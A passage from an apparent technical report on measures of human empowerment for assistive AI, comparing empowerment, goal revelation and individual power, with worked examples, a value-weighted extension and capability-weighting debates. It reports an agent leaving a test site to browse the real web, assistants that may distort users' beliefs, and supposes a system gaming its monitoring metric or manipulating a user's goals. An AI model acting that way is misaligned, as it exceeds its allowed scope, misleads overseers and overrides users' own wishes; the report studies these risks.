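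The floor rises with individual power and reaches $\log_2 N$ when every goal is certain. A robot that raises individual power therefore raises the guaranteed minimum of revelation, and with it the minimum of realised influence and empowerment. The chain does not guarantee that raising any of these quantities raises individual power.

According to the paper, Anthropic's language model Claude did the derivations and drafted the text under one author's direction, and the team used fresh copies of Claude and Google's Gemini to look for mistakes. The proofs are short, and readers can recompute the two examples below by hand.

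### A board of switches

A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms, and her goal is to get into one of the rooms. The hall also has a board of seven switches on the wall, which have nothing to do with any of the goals. She has three steps, and in each she can head for a room, flip a switch or wait. The robot can either lock the doors and let the switches move, or unlock the doors and freeze the switches.

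With the switches free, she has eight distinguishable actions at each step, since she can flip one of the seven or leave them alone. That makes $8^3 = 512$ paths, or 9 bits. With the doors unlocked, she stays in the room she enters, so a path is fixed by which room she chooses and when. There are $4 \times 3 = 12$ such paths, plus the one in which she waits throughout, which makes $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits.

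| | Switches free, doors locked | Doors unlocked, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Goals she can attain | None | All four |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Empowerment, counting paths | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, counting end states | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |

A robot that maximises her empowerment locks every door. She could use the switches to signal which room she wants, which would raise revelation to at most 2 bits, but the doors would stay locked.

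The example doesn't depend on counting paths or on rooms that nobody can leave. Under the original definition, which counts end states, the board still scores higher because she can reach 64 arrangements of the switches but only five places. If she could move freely between the hall and the rooms, she would have $5^3 = 125$ paths, or 6.97 bits, still less than the board's 9. A longer horizon widens the gap. With ten steps, the board scores 30 bits and the original rooms 5.36. Jacob Cannell's case for empowerment relied on useful things multiplying a person's later options. Here nothing in the rooms does that, and the switches supply new paths at every step.

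Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, found something similar in a setting that nobody had built as a counterexample. They estimated how much influence AI agents had on the websites and software tools they used. They based the estimate on what the agents did, so it corresponds to realised influence in the chain, not to empowerment itself. In three of four groups of web tasks, influence and task reward rose together, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. But on tasks in a copy of Reddit, one model, Qwen2.5, left the test site in 40 per cent of its attempts and browsed the real web, so it had a high influence score even though it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, the smaller models invented invalid commands, got a variety of error messages back, and had higher influence scores than the largest model. The models date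 from 2024 and 2025, and the study measured the agents' own influence, not that of a person they were helping. Still, the error messages closely match the switches, because the agents could reliably produce them and had no use for them.

### An interface that delivers the wrong thing

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an even smaller example to show that goal revelation is not a better objective than empowerment, even though it ignores the switches. A person has two possible goals, and an interface brings about the one she pursues nine times in ten. The tenth time, it fails in a way that doesn't depend on her goal. Revelation is 0.9 bits, because an observer learns her goal in nine cases and learns nothing about it in the tenth. If the two results are swapped, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, an observer who knows of the swap can still read off her goal nine times in ten,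 and revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person's success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero, and the floor $B$ falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

The general result covers any number of goals and any relabelling of them. No formula based only on revelation, or on any other statistic that stays the same when the goals are relabelled, can guarantee a minimum chance of success. Empowerment is also such a statistic. If the two goals are the two floors of a lift, swapping the wires behind the buttons sends the passenger to the wrong floor but leaves them with as many distinguishable outcomes as before.

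A real passenger would soon notice and press the other button, which would restore her success rate to 90 per cent. The proof assumes that she keeps behaving as before, so it applies most directly to decisions people make only once and to interfaces too complicated to relearn. It also applies to a robot that works out what she wants and brings about something else, because switching buttons would not help her.

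Researchers who design interfaces had already met this problem. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train devices such as artificial limbs to interpret a user's signals without being told what the user was trying to do. They pointed out that shuffling the keys of a keyboard makes it much harder to use but doesn't change how much information passes from keys to characters. They assumed that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, so their score rewards consistent commands as well as the information passed. Across 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, steering simulated robots and playing games, the score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with success at the task. In a trial with 12 people using a distorted mouse, an interface trained on the score for under half an hour let them reach their targets faster than a random one did.

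Individual power does not need the assumption about noise, because it depends directly on whether the person gets what she was after. It does need a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them, and Reddy and colleagues needed neither. But their term would miss a user who keeps giving the same command and getting the wrong result, since her commands would be no noisier than before.

### Agreement in random worlds

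Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran a simulation to compare the scores in environments that weren't designed to separate them. Each simulated state offers a person eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The five outcomes are also the five possible goals, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve her goal. They generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each and computed every score for every state, with $\zeta = 1$ and no discount.

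Empowerment, revelation and the floor fell in the predicted order in all 50,000 states, averaging 0.585, 0.497 and 0.274 bits. So people pursuing goals used most of the available influence, and the floor guaranteed a little over half of what they revealed. Five goals allow up to 2.32 bits of revelation, and most of the shortfall came from the randomness of the outcomes. In a third of the states two goals had the same best action, but this accounted for only 0.14 bits of the shortfall on average.

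The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of states that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| | Empowerment and revelation | Revelation and floor | Empowerment and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tau within an environment | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Same best state | 57.8% | 41.8% | not reported |

A tau of 0.58 means that two scores order about 79 per cent of pairs the same way. The floor always rises with individual power here, so empowerment and individual power agree to the same degree. Two unrelated scores would choose the same state out of 50 only 2 per cent of the time, so the 57.8 per cent shows stronger agreement than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests. The misses were also usually close. On average, the state with the most revelation had more empowerment than 98 per cent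 of the others.

But the design favours agreement, as the paper acknowledges. Every outcome is somebody's possible goal, so no influence is irrelevant, unlike with the switches. Each action has a known chance of producing each goal and the person chooses accordingly, so nothing is scrambled. Adding irrelevant influence or scrambling can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. Agreement also fell as the worlds grew. Tau between empowerment and revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. A home or a city has far more than eight outcomes, and most of them are nobody's goal, so the simulation gives little reason to expect the scores to agree there.

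### Estimating a floor from records

A designer can compute the floor $B$ before releasing a system, but nobody can read it off a record of what users did, because it depends on how they would have fared with goals they did not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor from two frequencies. Divide the record into sessions in which the user has one goal each. Let $P$ be the share of sessions in which the goal she pursued came about, and $Q$ the chance that a goal drawn at random from the list came about, whatever she wanted. Then

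$$\text{Rev} \;\geq\; P\log_2\frac{P}{Q} + (1 - P)\log_2\frac{1 - P}{1 - Q}.$$

The right-hand side measures how far the success rate is from chance. Unlike $B$, it allows goals to overlap.

Ben's taxi always drops him at one of four listed places, so a place drawn at random has a 25 per cent chance of being where he ended up. If he gets where he wanted 80 per cent of the time, the floor is $0.8 \times \log_2 3.2 + 0.2 \times \log_2 0.267 = 0.96$ bits out of a possible 2. If instead the taxi fails to come the other 20 per cent of the time, the chance rate is 20 per cent and the floor is 1.2 bits, while the true revelation is 1.6 bits. The floor is lower because it uses only whether each session succeeded, not how. If the listed goals overlapped so much that a random one came about in 70 per cent of sessions, an 80 per cent success rate would give a floor of only 0.04 bits.

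The main difficulty is that the formula requires data on what each person was trying to do and whether it happened, and a log may contain neither. The amount of data is a smaller problem, since a thousand sessions would be enough to estimate an 80 per cent success rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. They mostly rated the potential for distortion, because transcripts often do not show what users value or what they do afterwards. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

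An operator who treated a thumbs-up or a sent message as success would count these sessions as evidence that users were getting what they wanted. Sharma and colleagues found that severe cases were rare. The most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, so these cases would barely change the average. But they are the ones that someone watching for a loss of human control would most want to find. The formula also assumes that a user's goal is settled before the session and does not depend on the assistant, which is false when the assistant changes what the user wants.

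Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want operators to use the floor for monitoring and not as a training signal, since "rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement." An assistant trained to raise the figure could steer people towards requests it finds easy to fulfil, or influence how sessions are labelled. Training could also exploit a defect in the formula, which gives a positive score to any success rate that differs from chance, even a lower one. With two goals, where the chance rate is 50 per cent, a taxi that always goes to the wrong place scores 1 bit, the same as a perfect taxi. With four goals, a taxi that is always wrong scores 0.42 bits and one that ignores the passenger scores zero. A system that began below chance could therefore raise its score by failing more consistently. Anyone who uses the figure as a monitor also has to check that people succeed more often than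 chance.

### Dependence on the listed goals

The switches are irrelevant only because no goal on the list mentions them. Suppose a designer adds seven goals, one for being the first to flip each switch. The person can then attain seven of the eleven goals with the switches free, which gives her $\log_2 7 = 2.81$ bits of individual power, but still only four, or 2 bits, with the doors unlocked. A robot that maximises individual power would then lock the doors, as the empowerment robot did. The theorems hold for either list, so they can't be used to choose between them.

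Goal revelation, like individual power in Ben's case, does not distinguish a clinic from a third shop. Suppose the four rooms are a clinic and three shops, and the robot has time to unlock either the clinic or two of the shops before the person moves. Unlocking the shops gives her 1.58 bits of empowerment, 1.5 bits of revelation and 1 bit of individual power. Unlocking the clinic gives her 1 bit of empowerment, 0.81 bits of revelation and 0 bits of individual power. All three scores are higher for the shops, even if she is ill.

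## Adding the worth of options to the formula

In the four-room example, all three scores were higher for the two shops because every room counted once. If a weight made the clinic count for more than the two shops together, the robot would unlock the clinic instead. A designer can put such a weight in several places in the formulas, with different effects.

### A value term in empowerment

Let $v(s')$ be a number stating how good outcome $s'$ is for the person. *Value-weighted empowerment* adds the average of this number to the mutual information between actions and outcomes:

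$$\mathfrak{E}_b(s) = \max_{p(a)} \left( I(A;S' \mid s) + b\,\mathbb{E}[v(S')] \right).$$

The constant $b$, which is zero or more, converts worth into bits.

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, built an objective of this kind for an agent that learns a task for itself. At each step the agent receives a reward $R$, which measures how well it is doing, and it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

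$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(\alpha R(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \frac{p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

Here $p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, s_t)$ is the probability that the agent took action $a_t$, given that the state changed from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The average of the logarithm is the mutual information between action and next state, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight reward and empowerment, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. Leibfried and his co-authors proved that every state has a unique optimal value under this objective and that an iterative algorithm converges to it. They did not consider an agent that helps a person, so the following application to people's options, including its numbers, is this report's own work and not a published result.

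Suppose every action has a certain outcome. The mutual information is then just the entropy of the outcomes. Let $q(s')$ be the share of the time the person ends up at $s'$, and define

$$Z = \sum_{s'} 2^{b\,v(s')}, \qquad q^*(s') = \frac{2^{b\,v(s')}}{Z}.$$

Substituting $q^*$ shows that, for any $q$,

$$H(q) + b\sum_{s'} q(s')\,v(s') = \log_2 Z - \sum_{s'} q(s') \log_2 \frac{q(s')}{q^*(s')}.$$

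The last sum is the *relative entropy* of $q$ and $q^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The maximum is therefore

$$\mathfrak{E}_b(s) = \log_2 \sum_{s'} 2^{b\,v(s')}.$$

An option of worth $v$ counts as much as $2^{bv}$ options of worth zero. At $b = 0$ every option counts once, and the score is $\log_2 N$ again. When $b$ is large, only the best option matters, because the score lies between $b\,v_{\max}$ and $b\,v_{\max} + \log_2 N$, and $\log_2 N$ is small relative to $b\,v_{\max}$.

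Leibfried and colleagues' general solution is also the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, but it sums over actions and includes a correction for how well the outcome identifies the action. If two buttons lead to the same room, each gets half the credit, so the room counts once. Without that correction, the formula would reward the agent for varying its actions whether or not this affected the outcome, as several popular learning algorithms do.

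If $b = 1$ and Ben's home and all the shops have a worth of 0, clearing the path to two more shops gives him $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Clearing the path to the clinic gives him $\log_2(2 + 2^{v})$ bits, where $v$ is the worth of the clinic, so the robot clears the clinic path if $v$ is above 1. At $v = 2$, the clinic path gives him 2.58 bits.

Even with the value term, adding an option never lowers a menu's score, however bad the option is, because $2^{bv}$ is always positive. In the malaria example, bed nets scored higher than draining the marsh, 3.32 bits to 3, because a villager with a net could also choose to be ill. If illness has a worth of −5, the nets still score 3.01 bits. The robot would still choose the nets, but almost any disadvantage to using them would make it drain the marsh instead.

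Bad outcomes do lower the score when people can reach them by accident. If the lift that goes to the wrong floor one time in ten serves an upper floor that is on fire, with a worth of −10, and a lower floor with a worth of 0, its user should always press the button for the lower floor. The score is then −1 bit, the average worth of the trips, whereas a lift that never leaves the lower floor would score 0 bits. A robot maximising ordinary empowerment would keep the faulty lift running, because it provides 0.53 bits and a lift that stays put provides none. With the value term, the robot would take the faulty lift out of service.

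### Trading choice for worth

Sen objected to counting options because three excellent ones and three dreadful ones score the same. If each excellent option has a worth of 1, each dreadful one has a worth of 0 and $b = 1$, the formula gives the excellent menu $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits and the dreadful one $\log_2 3 = 1.58$.

The value term also allows the score to rise when the person has fewer options. Suppose the robot can replace the three excellent options with a single option of worth 3. The person then has no choice, but her score rises from 2.58 bits to 3. Removing options without adding anything lowers the score, since each option adds to the sum. The risk arises when the robot can give her something very good by taking away her say.

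In general, one option of worth $V$ outscores $n$ options of worth $v$ when

$$b > \frac{\log_2 n}{V - v}.$$

In this example the threshold is $1.58 / 2$, or about 0.79. Lowering $b$ below that protects the three options but also makes worth count for less everywhere else.

| Menu | $b = 0$ | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options of worth 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
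| Seven options of worth 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Three options of worth 1 | 1.58 | 2.08 | 2.58 | 4.58 |
| One option of worth 3 | 0 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 9.00 |

Most people would probably want the three excellent options to rank above seven dreadful ones, which requires $b$ above 1.22. Someone who also wants the three to rank above the single option of worth 3 needs $b$ below 0.79, so no value of $b$ meets both conditions. If worths range from 0 to $R$, a designer can guarantee that a single option never beats two by setting $b$ to $1/R$ or less. But then two of the worst options rank at least as high as the best option alone.

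It is less clear that the single option should lose than that the seven dreadful ones should. A hospital does its patients no wrong by offering one treatment that works instead of three that hardly do. But most people would object to having one good career or place to live to choose from instead of three poor ones. The formula gives the same answer in both cases because it includes nothing about the treatment or the career except its worth of 3.

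Leibfried and colleagues ran into the same conflict in their experiments. In a small grid world with a goal in the lower left corner, they computed the value of every cell at several settings. With empowerment alone, the highest values were in the open area at the upper right, and cells near corners and dead ends scored low. With reward alone, the highest values were next to the goal. They then tested two versions of their method on simulated robots, running each ten times. Adding empowerment improved early learning on three pendulum tasks and some of the harder walking tasks, but neither version consistently beat the strongest algorithm without empowerment. They did not find this surprising, since a task may give high rewards in places where the agent has few options. They suggest changing the balance between the two terms as learning proceeds.

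A designer who is helping people can instead keep the choice and worth terms separate. At $b = 1$, the three excellent options score 1.58 bits for choice and 1 for worth, and the single option scores 0 and 3. The robot could pursue worth as long as the choice score does not fall. Heitzig and Potham describe a similar rule for their own measure, under which the robot helps whoever is giving it instructions but takes only actions it expects to keep long-term human power at or above its present level. They warn that a constraint can leave the robot with no permitted action. A constraint can also be too strict, since one based on the plain count of options would forbid the robot to close two of Ben's three identical shops in exchange for a clinic.

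### Weights on goals

Individual power offers another place for worth. Each goal $g$ gets a weight $w_g$, and the score becomes

$$I_w(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} w_g\, C^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham do not give a weighted version, and the adaptation of their proof here is new working that no referee has checked.

The proof starts from a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu, under which a continuous, increasing and independent ranking of lists of numbers must order them by a sum with one term per number. Neutrality then makes every term the same function $f$. Without neutrality, Debreu's theorem still applies, provided that at least three goals matter, but each goal has its own function $f_g$. The axiom on unattainable goals makes $f_g(0) = 0$ for every goal. Delay invariance then restricts each function to the form $w_g C^{\zeta}$, with the same exponent $\zeta$ for every goal. The weights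 $w_g$ are therefore the only freedom that a designer gains by giving up neutrality.

| Axiom | With weights |
|---|---|
| I1, neutrality | Fails, except among goals of equal weight |
| I2, more capability is better | Holds if every weight is above zero |
| I3, independence | Holds |
| I4, unattainable goals | Holds, as long as adding a goal leaves the other weights alone |
| I5, reliability | Fails as stated |
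| I6, delay invariance | Holds |
| I7, composition | Holds if the weight of a combined goal is the product of the separate weights |

The reliability axiom can fail when the less attainable goal has the larger weight. Suppose seeing a doctor has a weight of 10 and buying groceries a weight of 1. With the minibus, Ben's capabilities for these were 0.648 and 0.9. The axiom implies that moving 0.1 of capability from the doctor to the groceries should raise the score, but the two goals' contribution to the sum falls from 5.01 to 4.00. The axiom therefore needs to be narrowed, for example to say that each further step towards certainty on the same goal counts for more than the last. This still requires $\zeta$ to be above 1. At $\zeta = 2$, a shift between different goals always raises the score if the goal that gains has the higher product of weight and capability.

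Weights can also correct the unweighted score's tendency to favour goals that are already easy to attain. For Ben, a weight of 1.4 on seeing a doctor is enough to make an improvement in that capability count for more than an equal improvement in his capability to buy groceries.

Under the composition axiom, scores for unconnected parts of life add. Suppose one part offers two certain goals with weights 1 and 3, and another offers four certain goals of weight 1. Each part scores 2 bits. If weights multiply, the eight combined goals have a total weight of 16, or 4 bits, as the axiom requires. Adding the weights instead gives a total of 24, or 4.58 bits. Multiplying weights amounts to adding worths, because $2^{bv}$ turns sums into products. So the axiom holds only if the worth of two unconnected goals together is the sum of their separate worths.

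When every listed goal is certain, $I_w$ equals value-weighted empowerment with $w_g = 2^{b v_g}$. When outcomes are uncertain the two can differ, but part of the earlier inequality between the unweighted scores survives. Take a single choice in which the goals are the possible outcomes, $\zeta$ is 1 and the person is fully rational. Let $p(s')$ be the chance of outcome $s'$ under some way of choosing actions, and $m(s')$ the best chance that any one action gives it. Then

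$$I(A;S') + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 w(S')] \;\leq\; \sum_{s'} p(s') \log_2 \frac{m(s')\,w(s')}{p(s')} \;\leq\; \log_2 \sum_{s'} m(s')\,w(s').$$

The left side, at its maximum, is value-weighted empowerment, and the right side is weighted individual power.

The two measures can differ greatly when accidents are dangerous. For the lift with the burning upper floor, value-weighted empowerment was −1 bit, and it would be −10 bits if the fire had a worth of −100. Weighted individual power, with the same worths and $\zeta = 2$, is −0.30 bits in both cases. Ending up in the fire counts only as failing to reach the lower floor, so the score would be the same if the lift got stuck one time in ten instead. Giving "arrive unharmed" a very large weight does not help, because that goal also succeeds nine times in ten, and the loss cannot exceed $2\log_2(1/0.9) = 0.30$ bits. Heitzig and Potham's long-term score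 would also include the power that an injured person loses later, but not her pain.

Weights of zero cause a different problem. Suppose a designer lists two goals, being well nourished and fasting, and gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. A person with a full cupboard can attain either and scores $\log_2(1 + 0) = 0$ bits. A person who is force-fed will be well nourished whatever she does, and she also scores 0 bits. The score therefore misses the difference between having a choice and having none, which Sen separated capabilities from functionings to capture. It still places a starving person, who can attain no goal of positive weight, far below them both.

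A weight of 0.1 on fasting restores a difference of 0.14 bits. This satisfies the axiom that more capability is always better, but the freedom to fast still counts for little, and the robot would give it up for any larger gain elsewhere. A better remedy may be to list "eat without being forced" as a separate goal. With a weight of 1, it gives the person with the full cupboard 1 bit or more and adds nothing for the person under force. Worth then depends on how a meal comes about as well as on the meal, so the world model's states have to record whether anyone used force.

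### Averaging over preferences

The value $v$ has so far been one number per option, as if everyone agreed. An alternative is to suppose that a person will choose her favourite option and to average her satisfaction over the preferences she might have, as Arrow suggested. Alexander Turner and colleagues used such an average in 2021, under the name POWER, in their proof that optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives. They take a distribution over reward functions and, for each function, work out how much reward the best possible policy would collect from a given state. POWER is the average of these amounts, leaving out the reward of the present state and rescaling for the discount. For a person who chooses once and stays with the result, it reduces to

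$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\max_{x \in A} u(x)\right],$$

where $u$ is a possible preference and $A$ her menu.

Turner and colleagues were interested in the power of the AI, but the same average can describe a person's options. It includes worth if the possible preferences lean towards better options. Let $u(x) = v(x) + \varepsilon_x$, where $v$ is the worth on which people broadly agree and $\varepsilon_x$ is a personal taste, drawn separately for each option. If the tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, the average has an exact form:

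$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x} u(x)\right] = \frac{1}{b} \log_2 \sum_{x} 2^{b\,v(x)} + \frac{0.83}{b}.$$

Economists who study choices between separate alternatives, such as driving or taking the train to work, call this the *log-sum* and use it to estimate what a new alternative is worth to travellers. Apart from the scale and a constant, it equals value-weighted empowerment when outcomes are certain.

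This gives $b$ a meaning that a designer could investigate. The standard deviation of people's tastes is $1.85/b$, so a larger $b$ means that people agree more about worth. Setting $b$ to 1 means assuming that tastes typically vary by nearly two units of worth, more than the difference between a dreadful option and an excellent one in Sen's example.

The economists' model also predicts that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to $2^{bv}$. If she could choose among all three options of worth 1 and the single option of worth 3, at $b = 1$ she would pick the option of worth 3 with probability $8/14$, or 57 per cent. So a robot that replaces the three with the one raises average satisfaction, but 43 per cent of people would have preferred one of the options they lost.

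The seven dreadful options rank high because of the tail of the Gumbel distribution, which always leaves some chance that a person will love one of them. If tastes instead varied evenly between 0 and 1, the average for $n$ options of worth $v$ would be $v + n/(n+1)$. Three excellent options would then give 1.75, and dreadful options could never reach 1, however many there were. But a single option of worth 3 would give 3.5 and rank well above both. How far having more options can make up for their low quality therefore depends on the designer's assumption about tastes, especially extreme ones. Data about ordinary choices provide little evidence about those extreme tastes.

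Drawing each taste separately also brings back the problem of similar options. A traveller who likes red cars probably likes blue ones, but if a red car and a blue car have equal worth, the log-sum still adds a full bit for the second colour. Economists handle this by grouping similar alternatives and letting tastes within a group be correlated, but somebody has to decide on the groups.

In the goal-based score, the natural counterpart is a probability for each goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could start with no view of what people want, update its beliefs as it watches them, and replace the plain sum over goals with an average under those beliefs. Depending on how fast it learned and forgot, the robot would fall between one that only empowers and one that only assists. Weighting by probability alone would neglect rare emergencies, so a sensible weight multiplies how likely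 a person is to want something by how much it would matter. If Ben wants a doctor one day in twenty and a third shop every other day, but the doctor matters 60 times as much on the days he wants one, the weights are $0.05 \times 60 = 3$ for the doctor and $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ for the shop.

If the score depends on the robot's beliefs about Ben's goals, the robot has a reason to change those goals. With equal probabilities for his four original goals, the average of his squared capabilities gives −0.84 bits. If the robot persuaded him that he wanted only to stay at home, and updated its beliefs to match, the score would rise to 0 without any change in what he could do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by fixing the probabilities before the interaction starts and not letting them depend on the robot's policy. A designer could do the same, but the score would then not reflect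 anything the robot learned about Ben's goals.

### The cost of computing the score

In a world without chance, the program can find the outcomes without listing every sequence of actions. It marks the states a person can reach in one step, then those she can reach from there, and so on. With four directions of movement and ten steps on an empty grid, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sequences but only 121 possible end cells. For value-weighted empowerment, the program adds $2^{bv}$ for each end cell instead of 1.

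When chance plays a part, the program needs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between two calculations. Given the current proportions $p(a)$, it works out for each outcome how likely each action is to have caused it:

$$q(a \mid s') = \frac{P(s' \mid a)\,p(a)}{\sum_{a'} P(s' \mid a')\,p(a')}.$$

Then it sets new proportions, which favour actions whose outcomes identify them:

$$p(a) \;\propto\; 2^{\,\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a \mid S')]},$$

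where the average is over the outcomes of action $a$.

Suppose a lift's "up" button always works, while its "down" button works half the time and otherwise takes the passenger up. If the two buttons are initially pressed in equal proportions, a passenger who arrives upstairs pressed "up" with probability 2/3 and "down" with probability 1/3, while one who arrives downstairs must have pressed "down". Updating the proportions from these probabilities gives "down" a proportion of 0.46. Repeating the update gives 0.44, then 0.43, and the proportion eventually settles at 0.40. The empowerment is 0.32 bits.

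To include worth, the program adds $b\,\mathbb{E}[v(S') \mid a]$ to the exponent in the second calculation. Leibfried and colleagues proved that the algorithm still converges, and that its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, as it does without the added term. If $b = 1$, the lower floor is worth 1 and the upper floor is worth 0, the best proportion for "down" rises from 0.40 to 0.67 and the score is 0.58 bits.

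Including the worth of options adds less than 1 per cent to the computation over a hundred rounds of the algorithm. Each round already goes through the whole table of actions and outcomes twice. The program goes through the table one more time, before the first round, to calculate the average worth of each action, and then adds one number per action in each round.

The table takes the most computation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues could run the algorithm on all 50,000 states of their simulation because each table had only 40 entries, for eight actions and five outcomes. For ten steps on the grid, with some randomness in the moves, a table pairing every action sequence with each of the 121 cells would have about 127 million entries for every starting state. At twenty steps there are $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ sequences. Leibfried and colleagues avoid the sequences by adding up one-step empowerment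 along the agent's path, which in their grid world still gave high scores to places from which the agent could reach many others. The computation then grows with the square of the number of states, which is manageable for a grid but infeasible for a city.

For continuous movement, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes channel capacity as generally intractable unless the equations of motion are linear. It therefore treats the agent's actions as small pushes on a system that would otherwise drift, assumes normally distributed noise and a limit on total effort, and divides that effort among the directions in which pushing has the most effect. For groups, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of agents, and the method handled a simulated flock of 125. Other methods use learned approximations, which are faster but less exact.

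Individual power needs no search over proportions. The program works backwards from the final states once for each goal, and a weight adds one multiplication per goal. Heitzig and Potham's shortcut, which makes every state a goal, accommodates weights just as easily. In a world where people reach whatever state they aim for and the robot does not discount delay, the rule becomes

$$N_w(s) = w(s) + \sum_{s'} N_w(s'),$$

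with the weight of the present state in place of the 1. The heavier burden is the model of how people would behave when pursuing each goal, which the unweighted score needs too.

Weighting hardly changes the amount of computation, whichever formula the designer picks, but the designer must also obtain the worth of each option. These values need not be exact, because if none is off by more than $e$, the log-sum is off by at most $b\,e$ bits. For example, if a designer estimates the clinic at 2 and each extra shop at 0, with $b = 1$, Ben's robot clears the right path as long as no estimate is wrong by more than half a unit.

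Other cases can require many more judgments than Ben's. Ten functionings that a person either has or lacks make 1,024 combinations, and the worth of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts' worths, as it does for someone who needs both a diagnosis and the money for treatment. If the designer assumes that worths add, as the composition axiom requires for unconnected parts of life, ten numbers are enough. Without that assumption, asking Ben about every combination at one a minute would take about 17 hours, and his answers would give the weights only for him.

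## Choosing the weights and acting when they are disputed

A robot that serves a whole town needs weights that Ben's neighbours can accept too. The designer could take them from a public discussion, a philosopher's list, a survey, people's own behaviour or the statistics of what people write. These sources take very different kinds of work to use, and choosing one partly means deciding who has the authority to say what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Morten Byskov, who found at least 14 methods in use for selecting which capabilities to consider, before anyone weighs them.

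### Public reasoning or a list of ten

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, rejects any "pre-determined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by theorists" without public discussion. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, gives two reasons. The capabilities relevant to assessing poverty differ from those relevant to assessing human rights, so one list cannot serve every purpose. People also learn from discussing what matters, and a "fixed and final" list could not reflect what they learn.

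He has another reason, which concerns freedom itself. Crocker (2006), in *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, describes how Sen distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom, which is what people can achieve, from the process aspect, which is their own part in achieving it. A robot that guessed a town's weights correctly without asking anyone would serve the opportunity aspect but neglect the process aspect.

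Ingrid Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, reads Sen as holding that the people a policy affects should decide which capabilities count for that policy. Somebody then has to convene the discussion, get the quieter people to speak and settle disagreements, and Sen has never explained in detail how to do this. Discussion is also slow. A town meeting could set the weight given to a clinic once a year, but it could not meet every time a robot had to choose a path, so the robot would always be working from an earlier decision.

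Nussbaum thinks Sen's version has little to contribute to social justice until he commits to a list. Hers has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In her early work she defended the list as an account of essential human traits. Later she argued that a life without any one of the ten falls below what human dignity requires. Nussbaum (2014) says that the list, like a well-written constitution, is demanding, and that no nation fully meets either.

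Nussbaum answers the charge that she is imposing her own idea of a good life by saying that the entries on her list are abstract, so each country can work out the details, and that the list is open to revision. She also hopes that people with different religions and philosophies could all endorse it for their own reasons. Governments would secure each capability and leave citizens to decide whether to use it. Robeyns, Sen and others answer that this still leaves too little to democratic discussion. Part of the dispute is about the list's status, since a philosopher who proposes a list to fellow citizens does not claim a ruler's authority. The two approaches may also differ little in practice. A lecturer observes in the notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* that Robeyns, who favours a procedure, does much the same as Nussbaum when she proposes a list to a highly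 educated audience, hears objections and amends it.

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, apply Nussbaum's list to AI systems. They argue that designers need some such selection because expanding a capability, such as the capability to become a hitman, does not always help people flourish. They propose that an auditor ask which central capability a tool affects, and then whether the conversion factors in people's lives let them benefit. But the list has no weights. Nussbaum regards the ten capabilities as incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them, and rejects trade-offs between them. If a robot could take Ben either to the clinic or to his sister, it would be choosing between bodily health and affiliation, and the list gives no basis for preferring one.

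### Weights in working measures

Researchers who measure poverty or evaluate health care have to choose weights before people agree on them. The Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme and an Oxford research centre launched in 2010, covers health, education and living standards. It weights the three equally and divides each one's weight equally among its indicators. The ICECAP measures, which health economists developed to assess capabilities, take their weights from surveys of the public. The table gives the weights in ICECAP-A, the version for adults.

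| Measure | Components | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty index | Nutrition; child mortality | 1/6 |
| | Years of schooling; school attendance | 1/6 |
| | Cooking fuel; sanitation; drinking water; electricity; housing; assets | 1/18 |
| ICECAP-A | Attachment; stability | About 22% |
| | Autonomy; achievement; enjoyment | About 18% |

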